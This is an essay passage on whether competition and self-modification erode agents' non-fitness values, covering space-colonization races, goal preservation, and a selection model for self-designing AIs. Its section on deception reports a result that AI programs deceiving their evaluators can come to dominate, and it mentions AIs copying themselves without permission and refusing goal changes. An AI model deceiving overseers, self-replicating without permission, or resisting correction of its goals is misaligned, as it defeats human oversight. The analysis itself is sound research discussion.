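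Setting a date in advance to stop growing would solve this for an agent on its own, but a rival could gain by choosing a later date. At 5% growth, an agent that stops a century later ends up about 130 times as rich. Agents with excellent values might spend a very long time postponing their dates to get ahead of each other.

They would eventually have a reason to stop, because growth has to slow down. Once a civilization has used up the opportunities at home, it can grow only by spreading outwards. At a constant speed, the volume it has reached after t years is proportional to t³, and the growth rate of that volume is 3/t per year. Now suppose that each year brings a small, constant chance h of losing everything before it can be enjoyed. The agent expects to gain by waiting only while 3/t is greater than h, so the best time to start spending is

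t = 3 / h

If the risk is 0.1% a year, the wait is 3,000 years. If it is one in a billion a year, the wait is 3 billion years, by which time there may be little left to reach. The delay is finite in both cases, and an agent that can calculate this will eventually stop waiting.

This assumes that spending is safe once it begins. If rivals can take what an agent has collected, the agent must keep up with them even after expansion ends, and it may never be safe to spend. It also assumes that the agent would still want concerts after behaving like a fitness-maximizer for three billion years.

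### Burning the cosmic commons

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled a race to colonise space in which the leaders never stop to enjoy what they have won. Colonists live at "oases" such as stars, build up resources there and launch "seeds" towards other oases. Nobody can enforce property rights over an empty oasis, so it belongs to whoever lands first. Colonists start with varied values and are free to act on them. Far enough from the starting point, however, the front consists only of those who kept up the highest sustainable average speed, because everyone slower has fallen behind.

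Hanson derived how such colonists would behave. On average, only one of the seeds launched from an oasis at the front survives to settle another. If two survived, the colonists could make their seeds faster by launching fewer of them or building them to be more fragile, and their descendants would pull ahead of the supposed front. The colonists would have "infinite patience", but only for investments whose returns kept pace with the moving front. Those who fell behind but kept their ancestors' preferences would try to catch up instead of settling down to build lasting civilizations. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks, because the colonists would leave behind resources that take too long to exploit.

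The trunks could be worth a great deal. Hanson thought the model might explain why so much starlight and matter in our part of the universe seems to be unused, and he noted that colonists with other preferences could follow in a slower second wave. A wave moving at 79% of the first one's speed would reach about half the volume, since 0.79 cubed is 0.49. Hanson listed the second wave as a gap in the analysis, along with the possibility that colonists could coordinate and that the preferences of those left behind could change.

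Property rights would be hard to impose on the colonization front. Hanson (1998) explained in a discussion-list email, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, that any effective rights would slow colonization and so reward people who ignored them. The resources needed to catch these "sooners" would grow roughly exponentially with their lead.

Hanson (2008) returned to the subject in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, with a version in which even a moderately developed oasis can fight off invaders using few resources. Life at the frontier is still meager, because colonists who use resources on luxuries grow or travel more slowly than those who don't. He gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants in a million years, so the scenario is worth studying but far from a forecast.

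### A race between two civilizations

Shulman and Hanson disagree mainly about how much speed a civilization loses by having other values, and about how far the race has to run. A short calculation shows how sensitive the outcome is to both. Suppose the Eudaimonians and the Locusts start 10 light-years apart, expand in every direction at constant speeds, and can reach everything within 10 billion light-years. Whoever arrives first at a star keeps it. If the Eudaimonians' speed is k times the Locusts', the stars they reach first fill a sphere with radius

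k × 10 / (1 − k²) light-years

For a small penalty this is roughly 5 light-years divided by the penalty.

| Eudaimonians' loss of speed | Radius of the region they reach first | Their share of the reachable universe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 part in a trillion | 5 trillion light-years | 49.96% |
| 1 part in a billion | 5 billion light-years | 12.5% |
| 1 part in a million | 5 million light-years | 1 part in 8 billion |
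| 1% | 500 light-years | almost nothing |

In the first row, the sphere is so much larger than the reachable universe that the two sides split the universe almost equally, as Shulman expected. With a 1% loss, the Locusts surround the Eudaimonians after travelling about 1,000 light-years and take the rest. The radius grows in proportion to the starting distance, so the Eudaimonians would have more time if the Locusts came from further away. A head start would also help, since a civilization 1% slower than its light-speed rivals stays in front for about 9,900 light-years if it leaves a century before them, though this is still a small part of one galaxy.

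These shares matter only if the first to arrive can hold what it reaches. Suppose each side has half of the reachable universe and the Locusts use all their resources to attack. The next table shows what the Eudaimonians have left after setting aside enough resources for defence, depending on how many units of resources an attacker needs to overcome one unit of defence.

| Cost of overcoming one unit of defence | Share of Eudaimonian holdings spent on defence | Share of the reachable universe left for other purposes |
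|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 1% | 49.5% |
| 10 units | 10% | 45% |
| 2 units | 50% | 25% |
| 1 unit | 100% | 0% |

If attack takes fewer resources than defence, neither side can hold anything for long and arriving first gives little advantage. The Eudaimonians can still survive by arming as heavily as the Locusts, but they never reach a time when they can safely use their resources for what they value. The effects in the two tables also combine. If the Eudaimonians lose one part in a billion of their speed, they face rivals with seven times their territory, and they would need 70% of their resources for defence even if defence had a tenfold advantage. All these figures assume that they can move their defences to wherever the Locusts attack. If the Locusts could overwhelm one star system at a time before help arrived, holding territory would take more resources.

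Nobody knows which row is right. Hanson assumed that defence would take few resources, because seeds capable of taking over a settled oasis would need far more resources to build and send than the defences they had to beat, but he allowed that long-distance weapons might be practical. Carlsmith says people often tell him confidently that war in space would favour the defender, but he does not share their confidence. One commenter on his talk put the chance that defenders would have the advantage at perhaps 80%, while conceding that the most efficient structures in space might be easy targets because they couldn't dodge. Shulman's fallback is that a civilization worried about losing its stars could use them up quickly, which would save some of their value but require it to give up its longest plans.

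### Rivals who want the race itself

Two Eudaimonian civilizations racing each other would both welcome a treaty to slow down, and Carlsmith sees some hope that better technology will make such treaties easier to keep. Even an AI that cared only about making paperclips would sign, because it couldn't make paperclips from resources that had been burned up in the race.

A locust would refuse mutual restraint, which is why Carlsmith considers locusts a harder problem than arms races. It is useless to show restraint in the hope that a locust will do the same. Copying its strategy works only up to a point, because an agent that burns all the resources it passes will have none left to use when the race is over.

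How much the Eudaimonians would have left depends on when they stop copying the locusts. Shulman pointed out that burning resources for speed makes less sense as the reachable universe fills up, because fewer places are left to win. If the Eudaimonians burned everything they passed until they had covered 90% of the distance and spared the rest, they would keep the outer tenth of the sphere's radius, which contains 27% of its volume. Travelling 1% slower over that last tenth would leave them only 0.1% of the total distance behind. They would lose the other 73% of the volume but still save far more than the locusts would.

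Carlsmith lists several other ways in which good values could be a handicap, some more serious than others. For example, some agents have to protect vulnerable dependants, such as biological humans. The cost of feeding and housing a fixed number of people becomes a tiny share of an agent's wealth as that wealth grows, so dependants are a handicap mainly in the early stages, or when a rival threatens them to blackmail the agent.

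Preventing value drift also takes resources, which an agent can save if it doesn't care what its copies and successors want. Suppose checking for drift takes 0.1% of an agent's income. Growing from one atom to as many as the observable universe contains would take about 266 doublings. Over that period, the agent's odds against a rival that made no checks would fall by only 17%. But losing 0.1% of its speed would be ruinous in a race like the one above.

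The disadvantage from moral constraints is harder to estimate. An agent that refuses to lie, cheat or steal gives up some strategies completely, and saving resources for later doesn't get them back. The same is true when an agent considers the means bad in themselves. If the most productive economy runs on suffering or tyranny, an agent that opposes these can copy it only by causing what it wants to prevent. An agent that judges actions only by their overall results might accept this for the sake of a better future, but many people's values don't work that way. Carlsmith adds that the success of liberal societies over the past hundred years is weak evidence about which political systems would win in the long run, because the world has tried so few.

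As further examples, he suggests that an agent that never considers whether its strategy is a mistake may act sooner than one that does, and that some values may be easier to persuade people to accept than others.

A member of Carlsmith's audience pointed out that bad agents could have many of these handicaps too. A cruel agent might also have rules it won't break or dependants it must protect. Carlsmith agreed that he had made things easy for himself by choosing, from all possible values, the locusts' values, which nobody can bargain with. Real competition might never produce a locust. But he thinks selection pushes agents some way in that direction, because an agent that comes to want power for its own sake may gain an edge over one that wants it only as a means.

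Carlsmith concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways, and that the best futures would require some limits on competition from locust-like agents. If nobody created such agents and selection did not produce them, patient agents would be racing only each other, and all of them would gain by agreeing to stop.

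## Does self-modification stop the erosion or speed it up?

An agent that postpones its concerts for three billion years will hold them only if it still wants them at the end. In that time it might rewrite its own software, or design its successors, many millions of times, and any of those changes could alter what it wants. However, it can also take precautions that no animal can, such as checking that each copy has exactly the same goals as the original. These precautions would keep its values from drifting, but they would not stop other lineages from growing faster.

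### Why an agent would keep its goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain tendencies, including a tendency to preserve their own goals, unless someone deliberately counteracts them. An agent judges a change to itself, like any other action, by its current goals. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a talk on the paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning books, it would spend the rest of its existence destroying what it now loves. It therefore has a strong reason to refuse, and to check any upgrade for side effects on its goals.

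Omohundro also expects such agents to remove their own irrationalities. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles until the money ran out. Markets and natural selection penalize only weaknesses that a competitor is already exploiting, whereas a self-improving agent could look for all of its weaknesses in advance. Removing them would make agents more efficient without necessarily making them care less about music. Omohundro defines an agent as exploited when it loses resources and gets nothing it values in return, so a music lover who pays for a concert is not being exploited.

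Omohundro allows some exceptions to goal preservation, two of which matter for value erosion. If storing its goals took up much memory, an agent might delete the parts it never expected to use. That should seldom matter if Shulman is right that a probe's instructions about what to value would be a tiny part of its data. The other exception, which Omohundro credits to Shulman, arises in conflicts. An agent might give itself a real desire for revenge on anyone who harms it, even if taking revenge would badly harm the agent itself, and show this desire to rivals to deter them. Competition would then have changed the agent's values without a rival replacing it, and the agent might remain vengeful long after the threat had passed.

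Some philosophers dispute that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has, because it no longer has the goal by the time it stops pursuing it. A critic in an online discussion of the paper imagines Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. The critic thinks she is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and is choosing something that will prevent one.

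The dispute matters less for competition than it might seem. *How it could not be instrumental to preserve any goal*, a defence of the paper, grants that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. An agent that judges every future by its present goals will therefore protect them. But an agent that judges each future by the goals it would have then may prefer to give itself goals that are very easy to satisfy, as another participant in the discussion pointed out. An agent with such easy goals would probably leave few successors, so a competitive population would contain few agents of that kind.

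### Copying without mutation

An agent that wants to keep its goals also needs a reliable way to do so. Bostrom thinks advanced technology could make copying errors negligible. A program could compare each copy with the original several times before running it. A randomly corrupted copy would match the original's 256-bit digital fingerprint about once in 10^77 attempts. Designers could also encrypt a self-replicating machine's control system so that almost any random change would destroy the machine. Bostrom calls such machines "evolution-proof" and credits the idea to the engineer Eric Drexler.

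This would prevent random mutation, but an agent could still change in other ways. It might learn something that alters its outlook, or install a new ability that interacts unexpectedly with its old ones. If agents shared specialized modules, as Bostrom imagines uploads doing, a new combination could behave in ways that no module did separately. Bostrom doubts that even an advanced civilization could predict all such effects. Preventing them might require a ban on experiment, enhancement and social change, and he thinks such a static world would be undesirable in itself.

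Even rare changes add up if they mostly go one way. Suppose 0.1% of the descendants of eudaemonic agents become pure growers in each generation and none change back. Even if both types copied themselves at the same rate, half of the eudaemonic lineage would have become pure growers after 693 generations, which is less than two years at one generation a day.

Bostrom suggests "safety pacts", in which an agent gives others the power to undo a change if they think the agent would not have approved of the result beforehand. An upload could appoint an unmodified copy of itself as the overseer, but the copy would have to judge a mind that might be much cleverer than its own. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that improve themselves, describes theoretical work on how an agent could justify trusting a successor that it can't fully simulate.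 Mathematical results on goal preservation apply to idealized agents, and the survey treats it as an open question whether goals would survive many rounds of revision in systems built on language models. A revision may also change the procedure that chooses later revisions, in which case any earlier guarantee needs rechecking.

Bostrom's most serious objection applies even if copying is perfect. Some people alive today would upload themselves if they could, make many copies, and happily give up leisure to make more. If the original population includes people like this, perfect copying preserves their values too, and they come to dominate without any mutation. He sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population, so he concludes that preventing dangerous variants could play only a supporting role.

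### Selection between lineages and change within them

The Price equation, named after George Price, separates the effects of copying errors from those of competition. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* explains that it divides any change in a population's average into two parts. One part, called selection, arises because some parents have more offspring than others. The other, called transmission, arises because offspring differ from their parents. In symbols:

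change in average z = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w × d) / W

Here z is any measurable trait, w is the number of successors an agent leaves, and W is the average of w. For each agent, d is its successors' average z minus its own z. E means the average over all agents in the parent generation. Cov(w, z), the covariance, is the average of w × z minus the product of their averages. It is negative when agents with more of the trait tend to leave fewer successors.

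Suppose there are 100 agents and z is the share of income that each spends on music. Fifty music lovers spend 10% and leave two successors each, while fifty growers spend nothing and leave three each. The average share is 5%. If every copy is exact, the next generation has 100 music lovers and 150 growers, and the average falls to 4%. The formula gives the same result, since the average of w × z is 10, W is 2.5 and the average of z is 5, which makes the selection term (10 − 12.5) / 2.5, or −1 percentage point.

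| | Selection (points) | Transmission (points) | New average share spent on music |
|---|---|---|---|
| All copies are exact | −1.0 | 0 | 4.0% |
| Music lovers' successors spend only 8% | −1.0 | −0.8 | 3.2% |
| Growers' successors spend 2% | −1.0 | +1.2 | 5.2% |

Error-checked copying changes only the transmission column. In the second row it would prevent a loss of 0.8 points, but in the third it would remove the only thing keeping the love of music from dying out. It doesn't affect the point lost to selection. Even with exact copying in every generation and no music lover changing its values, music lovers would make up only 1.7% of the population after ten generations.

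The equation describes a single step. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* points out that the equation does not predict what happens in the next generation, when both terms may be different. The ten-generation figure therefore assumes that each type keeps leaving the same number of successors.

If the trait z is fitness itself and copying is exact, the equation becomes a version of what Ronald Fisher in 1930 called the fundamental theorem of natural selection:

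change in average fitness = variance of fitness / average fitness

A variance cannot be negative, so average fitness never falls. In the example, the variance is 0.25 and the average is 2.5, so average fitness rises by 0.1, to 2.6. It keeps rising until only the fittest of the original types remain. This assumes that each type's fitness stays constant. If offspring are less fit than their parents, that loss can cancel the gain.

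Self-modification could make transmission matter much more than it does in animals. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes Darwinian evolution, in which selection acts among existing AI variants, from Lamarckian evolution, in which later models or agents inherit what earlier ones learned. In its model, learning closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap in each generation. At 20% per generation, about 11% of the gap is left after ten generations, even if no lineage has displaced another. The paper also considers agents that decide how much effort to spend searching for better variants. Inherited learning could help music lovers become more efficient and catch up with growers, unless the remaining gap came from the music itself.

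An experiment with coding agents shows that transmission doesn't always push agents towards whatever works best. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave AI agents short statements of values and let them improve a program over 15 sessions. One statement favoured openness to change and told the agent to prefer bold transformations to safe adjustments, while another favoured conservation. At first, the system restored the original statement before each session, so an agent could not alter it. With the statement fixed this way, all ten openness runs scored higher than all ten conservation runs on a contest problem about drawing a polygon.

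When Liang and colleagues let the agents revise their statements, the differences in score between values shrank to about a third of their original size. Scores rose for agents that began with conservation and fell for those that began with openness. Most of the revised statements became highly specific to the task, and they tended to grow to several times their original length. The agents were not competing to leave copies, so these changes came entirely from transmission. The statements were advice about how to program, which is closer to an instrumental value than a terminal one. An agent might more firmly defend something it wanted for its own sake.

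### A tree of self-designed AIs

Biological mutations are usually small and mostly harmful, whereas a self-designing AI might produce a successor that has almost nothing in common with it. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) therefore replaces the random mutations of biological models with a branching tree of programs. Each program designs successors with certain probabilities, and no line of descent returns to an earlier program. People decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, and this allocation is the program's fitness. A program with a fitness of 3 leaves three times as much descendant "mass" as it had.

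A program can do well at first and still have unsuccessful descendants. Harris measures long-run success by the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a program's population of descendants grows each generation. He averages fitness across the descendants alive at one time, then takes the geometric mean of those averages over time. If a lineage's average fitness alternates between 1 and 4, its exponent is the square root of 1 × 4, or 2, although the ordinary average is 2.5. A lineage with a steady fitness of 2.1 would eventually displace it.

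A descendant can't have a higher lineage exponent than its ancestor, because the ancestor's lineage includes everything the descendant produces. When every program has a well-defined exponent, a branch whose exponent falls below the original program's ends up with a vanishing share of the population, though it may flourish for many generations first.

Nothing so far guarantees that fitness will rise. If each program designs exactly one kind of successor, and each successor is worse than the last, average fitness can fall to zero. Even a capable AI might design worse successors, since Harris notes that a temporary decline might be a necessary step towards a much better design.

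Harris's main result depends on a condition called η-locking (eta-locking). Every program's chance of producing a locked copy must be at least η, a fixed number that can be small but must be above zero. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and afterwards only clones itself. He proves that if fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness approaches the highest value that any line of descent can reach or get arbitrarily close to, and almost all of the population ends up near that value.

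The proof compares growth rates. For any fitness level slightly below the maximum, at least one program above that level eventually appears, and its locked copies then multiply at a constant rate forever. Unlocked programs may be just as fit, but they keep losing some of their offspring to locked lines. Harris shows that if the level is close enough to the maximum, everything outside the high-fitness locked lines grows no faster than that level, so those lines take over.

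Three designs illustrate the theorem. Design A loves music and has a fitness of 2. When it redesigns itself, it produces B, which cares only about growth and has a fitness of 3. B then produces C by mistake, which has a fitness of 1 and never finds anything better. Without locking, the whole population is B after one generation and C from then on. The table shows what happens if 10% of each design's offspring are locked copies.

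| Generation | A | B | C | Average fitness with locking | Average fitness without locking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 0% | 2.90 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 6.9% | 9.3% | 83.8% | 1.26 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 14.1% | 64.4% | 21.5% | 2.43 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2.8% | 97.1% | 0.1% | 2.97 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.4% | 99.6% | 0.0% | 3.00 | 1.00 |

Locking protects B from the effects of its own bad redesign. Even if only 1% of offspring were locked copies, B would still become the majority, two generations later than in the table.

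### Whose values a lock protects

Locking also works for A, whose locked copies still love music in generation 15 and are over 16,000 times as numerous as in generation 1. But their share of the population falls below half a percent because B's locked copies multiply faster. Without locking, B would have lost its advantage by redesigning itself, so in this case the ability to preserve values causes the population to converge on fitness.

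Growers that can lock their goals would also have no descendants who defect to other ways of life, as children from large human families often do. An agent that wanted to preserve its goals, as Omohundro describes, would lock them whether it wanted music or growth, so goal preservation gives eudaemonic agents no advantage over growers.

The result would be different if B loved music. Harris's theorem concerns how fit the surviving designs are, and any values the fittest designs have survive with them. If several designs with different values are equally fit, the theorem gives no reason for any of them to disappear. The strategy-stealing assumption matters here because it implies that agents with almost any values could compete equally well.

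A locked copy in Harris's model gives up all further improvement, whereas Omohundro's agent wants to keep its goals fixed and improve everything else. Harris's takeover theorem still applies to such an agent if love of music is treated as a trait that all of its descendants inherit. Suppose the best designs that love music can reach a fitness of 2.9, the best without it can reach 3, and neither group ever produces members of the other. Once both have reached their best, music lovers would fall from 99% of the population to 1% in about 271 generations. If the two groups could reach the same fitness, locking in a love of music would cause no lasting disadvantage.

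Even a disadvantage that shrinks towards zero can eliminate a lineage if it shrinks too slowly. In one of Harris's examples, one lineage has a constant fitness of 1, while another has a fitness of 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4 and so on. Both have a lineage exponent of 1, yet the second lineage's share of the population falls towards zero. If the two had started with equal numbers and the second lineage's shortfall had instead halved each time, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8 and so on, its share would have settled at about 22%. An agent whose values require a fixed expense, such as feeding a certain number of people, could also keep a lasting share if its wealth grew quickly enough.

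Copying errors can protect a slower-growing design. Suppose one design leaves three successors but half of them don't work, while a sturdier design leaves two and only a tenth of them fail. The sturdier design wins, by an average of 1.8 working successors to 1.5. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and Harris cites experiments with viruses that support it. Perfect copying would reverse the result, because the fragile design would then leave three working successors and the sturdier one two. If the sturdier design cared about music and the fragile one didn't, better copying would make the sturdier design's values less common.

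### When deception adds to fitness

The people who allocate computing power may reward something other than what they want. Harris considers a program whose fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving its evaluators. He proves that if fitness is bounded and η-locking holds, the population approaches the highest reachable level of both.

For example, suppose that capability can earn a program up to 10 units of computing power and deception up to one more. The most capable honest programs have a fitness of 10, and equally capable deceivers have 11. If honest programs start with 99% of the population and both types copy themselves exactly, honest programs fall to 1% in about 96 generations. Evaluators might hardly notice this, since programs that deceive them may be just as useful in other ways.

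The result depends on capability and deception being independent. In the model, any reachable level of capability can occur with any reachable level of deception, and a deceptive program is neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. If deception used computing power that a program needed for its work, the fittest programs might deceive very little. The result also assumes that deception raises fitness. If evaluators caught deceivers often enough and cut off their computing power, honest programs would be fitter, and selection in the same model would favour them.

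Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined task, instead of by human judgment. Programs might still find ways to score well without doing what people wanted, but they would no longer gain anything by deceiving a human evaluator. However, objective tests may be hard to design for qualities such as kindness or being good company. If the tests left out these qualities, programs that devoted resources to them would be at a disadvantage.

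High fitness does not guarantee a good outcome in other respects. Harris shows that if a program's expected usefulness depends smoothly on its fitness and is bounded above and below, the population's expected usefulness approaches its value at maximum fitness, which could be high or low. If a single bad program could cause unlimited harm, this prediction fails, because a few such programs might keep appearing after almost all the others had become highly fit.

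### Where the model may not apply

Harris's theorem needs an upper limit on fitness. Suppose instead that each new unlocked design is a thousand times as fit as the last, and that 10% of its offspring are locked copies, 1% are the next design and 89% don't work. The offspring of the newest design then outnumber everything that came before, so about 88% of the population doesn't work in every generation. Average fitness still reaches higher and higher values, but the population never concentrates on the fittest designs. Any agent that locked its whole design would soon be obsolete. Physical limits on energy and matter make endless growth of this kind unlikely, so the theorem may describe what happens after rapid improvement ends.

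In the model, people always control fitness, so it leaves out programs that steal computing power or copy themselves without permission. How much control people have over the reproduction of AI systems today is a separate, factual question. As long as people keep that control, they could reward music or kindness, and the fittest designs would then have those qualities.

The programs in the model also can't communicate, merge their code or respond to their rivals, so the model leaves out treaties, threats and the recombined modules that worried Bostrom. It also leaves out the choice music lovers would face if they saw growers pulling ahead. They could copy the growers' methods and postpone their concerts, or redesign themselves to stop wanting concerts. Omohundro's argument gives them a reason to postpone, but some might give up music anyway if they cared more about surviving.

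## Would consciousness, play and friendship survive because they are useful?

In the argument so far, music only uses up resources, but many of the things people value are also useful. Friends help each other through bad years, and a curious child picks up skills it will need later. Competition would therefore remove every value except fitness only if each of the others hindered an agent more than it helped.

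Suppose an agent spends a share s of its income on play, and play raises the return on the rest by a share b. Its holdings then grow at the rate

(1 − s) × (1 + b) × r

instead of r. Play that takes 10% of income pays for itself if it raises returns by more than about 11%. But a rival may find a cheaper way to get the same benefit. The next table compares three designs when r is 5% a year.

| Design | Share of income spent | Gain in returns | Growth per year |
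|---|---|---|---|
| Never plays | 0% | 0% | 5.00% |
| Plays | 10% | 20% | 5.40% |
| Uses a cheaper substitute | 2% | 20% | 5.88% |

Agents that play would increase their share of resources from 1% to 99% in about 2,300 years if they competed only with agents that never play. Agents with a substitute that does the same job as play using fewer resources could then displace them in about 1,900 years. A valued activity can therefore last only if nothing else does the same job with fewer resources.

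Whether agents value something is also separate from whether it exists. A pianist who plays at weddings only for the fee adds music to the world without valuing it, while an agent that values music but postpones its concerts forever adds none. Carlsmith gives the example of parents who hire a security guard out of love for their children. Competition among guards need not harm the children. Similarly, consciousness could survive even if nobody cared about it. It could also vanish while everyone cared about it, if they wrongly believed that their copies were conscious.

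### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom calls his first scenario "The Mindless Outsourcers". Some people upload themselves and make many copies, and researchers learn to isolate parts of an uploaded mind, or modules, and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which pushes everyone to standardize. An upload stops doing its own arithmetic because it can buy time on a better arithmetic module. Later it hires a language module, and then an executive module that examines its goals and runs its life. Bostrom compares uploads that insist on doing these things themselves to people who knit their own cardigans. Such uploads are less efficient and lose to their competitors over time. Each purchase makes sense on its own, but eventually there may be no conscious being left.

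Bostrom worries that nobody would be there to benefit from all the wealth. Companies and states are complex and capable, but most people assume they feel nothing beyond what their members feel. A world could be full of such structures and have no members who feel anything, and Bostrom writes that "in a sense, this would be an uninhabited society." He doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans, since he sees no fundamental moral difference between neurons and silicon.

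The scenario depends on how easily minds can be split into separate modules. A mathematics module might work only with a language module made to fit it, and both might have to fit the executive module. The most efficient unit could then be about as complex as a human mind. Similarly, a company may keep work in-house when finding and managing an outside supplier would cost more than it saves. But Bostrom sees no compelling reason to be confident that minds would stay undivided. The human mind's design may be best only for brains, which can't copy their modules or exchange large amounts of data directly.

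In the second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers are still conscious but do nothing except work. People enjoy jokes, dancing, sport and conversation because a liking for such things helped their ancestors. Bostrom sees no guarantee that this liking will help in future. The fittest agents might work without a break at dull, repetitive tasks to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

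### Consciousness

Natural selection can favour consciousness only if it affects what animals do, as Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025) point out in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*. *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles* distinguishes three possibilities: consciousness is an adaptation, an inseparable part of some other adaptation, or a useless by-product. If it is inseparable from flexible intelligence, every capable competitor will have it. If it is a by-product of the way brains work, competition is no reason to expect it in machines that work differently.

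Researchers have proposed many functions for consciousness. *What is consciousness and what it is for* associates it with complex tasks, particularly those that are new or require flexibility. Eva Jablonka and Simona Ginsburg link it to an open-ended kind of learning that combines several senses with memory and feelings of good and bad.

Some skilled behaviour doesn't seem to need conscious experience. People with blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the visual cortex, deny seeing objects in part of their field of view but still respond to them. Nicholas Humphrey studied a monkey called Helen who could use her eyes to guide her behaviour quite well even after surgery removed her visual cortex. Humphrey (2025), in *Phenomenal consciousness*, treats blindsight as a model of how animals without feelings perceive the world. But he thinks a conscious self brings an animal crucial psychological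 benefits. According to Fitch and colleagues, his view is that experiences that matter to an individual are harder to ignore.

Even if consciousness is useful to animals, machines may not need it, just as helicopters don't need feathers to fly. Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2025) make such an argument in *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness*. A mammal uses some of the same brain circuits to imagine a predator as to see one, and those circuits can trigger automatic reactions such as fear. It therefore has to know whether a predator is real, or it would keep fleeing from ones it had only imagined. They conclude that a machine without such reflexes could plan ahead without this awareness, however intelligent it became.

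They define experiential awareness narrowly, as the ability to identify the here and now and one's own place in it. A robot that plans ahead must keep its current sensor readings apart from its predictions, which seems close to that ability. They also take no position on whether such awareness involves feeling anything, so their argument doesn't settle whether an efficient machine would have feelings.

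Some evidence suggests that machines benefit from one proposed ingredient of consciousness. According to attention schema theory, consciousness depends on the brain's simplified model of its own attention. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) reports that an artificial system controlled its attention better when it had such a model. If the theory is right, competition would favour something like consciousness in machines too. But the experiment shows only that the model is useful, so critics of the theory can still doubt that having one feels like anything.

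Consciousness would be more secure if there were a task that only conscious systems could do efficiently. *The Principles of Human-like Conscious Machine* (2025) attributes this idea to Mogi, who calls it "conscious supremacy". Nobody has shown that such a task exists. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* acknowledges that even what consciousness does for animals is not definitively known.

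Researchers also disagree about whether a computer could be conscious. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) contrasts the view that the right computations are enough with the view that consciousness requires the right kind of biology. If consciousness requires biology, AI agents running on ordinary chips will not be conscious whatever they compute, and consciousness will last only as long as living creatures do.

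### Pleasure and pain

An animal that is hungry, thirsty and close to a predator has to decide what to do first. Brown and Birch, whose work Fitch and colleagues summarize, suggest that pleasant and unpleasant feelings provide a common scale for comparing such needs. A machine could perhaps compare its needs as numbers instead.

Bostrom's *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, considers how uploaded workers would feel. Their owners could adjust their moods directly, with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery, so how they feel would depend on which mood makes them most productive. In surveys around the world, people rate their happiness at 3.1 on average on a scale from 1 to 4. This suggests that moderate happiness was useful to hunter-gatherers, but it might not be useful to an upload in an office. Cheerfulness might have spread because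 it showed others that a person was healthy and well liked, in which case it could disappear when it no longer impressed anyone.

Bostrom thinks the most productive workers might be anxious ones who concentrate on avoiding mistakes. Joyful eagerness might instead be best for most jobs, and life could then be very pleasant. He thinks that in the longer run, AI designers might replace both pleasure and pain with an explicit calculation of how good each outcome is, which would remove a great deal of possible suffering along with the joy.

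### Curiosity and play

Hungry rats may prefer exploring an unfamiliar space to eating, and will even cross an electrified grid to reach one. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) explains that curiosity brings no immediate advantage but helps an animal learn useful skills.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues tested this idea in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* with a simulated animal in a small grid containing two boxes of food. The food escaped unless the animal ate it immediately after opening a box. Fitness was the amount it ate over its life. The animal learned by trial and error from rewards, and the researchers tried 54,000 ways of assigning those rewards to find which produced the fittest animals.

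In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of the animal's life and contained food for the next 10,000. The best reward scheme rewarded eating, but it also made hunger less unpleasant when the animal opened a box. Animals with this scheme "played" with the empty boxes while they were young, so they already knew how to find and open them when the food arrived. They ate more over their lives than animals whose rewards depended only on eating. Some other schemes produced more play, but those animals often failed to eat the food after opening the box.

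A liking for play can be another proxy for fitness, like hunger. But play helped partly because this animal learned slowly and couldn't work out beforehand what it would need to know. A better planner might explore as much as was useful without enjoying it. Copying could also reduce the need for play. Every kitten has to learn to hunt, but one program could explore a new environment and pass everything it learned to a million copies.

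Agents in a changing world would still have to explore, and nobody has found a perfect artificial version of curiosity. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that existing versions fail in characteristic ways. For example, a program that seeks surprises may keep watching random noise. If some form of curiosity survived, it might favour only the subjects that most improved an agent's fitness.

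### Art, beauty and costly signals

Much of human life seems to have no practical use. The mismatch between modern life and our evolved desires can't explain all of it, because our ancestors already did many such things during the ice ages. One explanation is costly signalling. A splendid tail is such a burden that only a healthy peacock can bear it, so it gives peahens reliable evidence of his condition. A poem or a lavish party may similarly show that someone has talent or money to spare. If advanced agents also needed to prove their qualities, art and play might survive as ways to do so.

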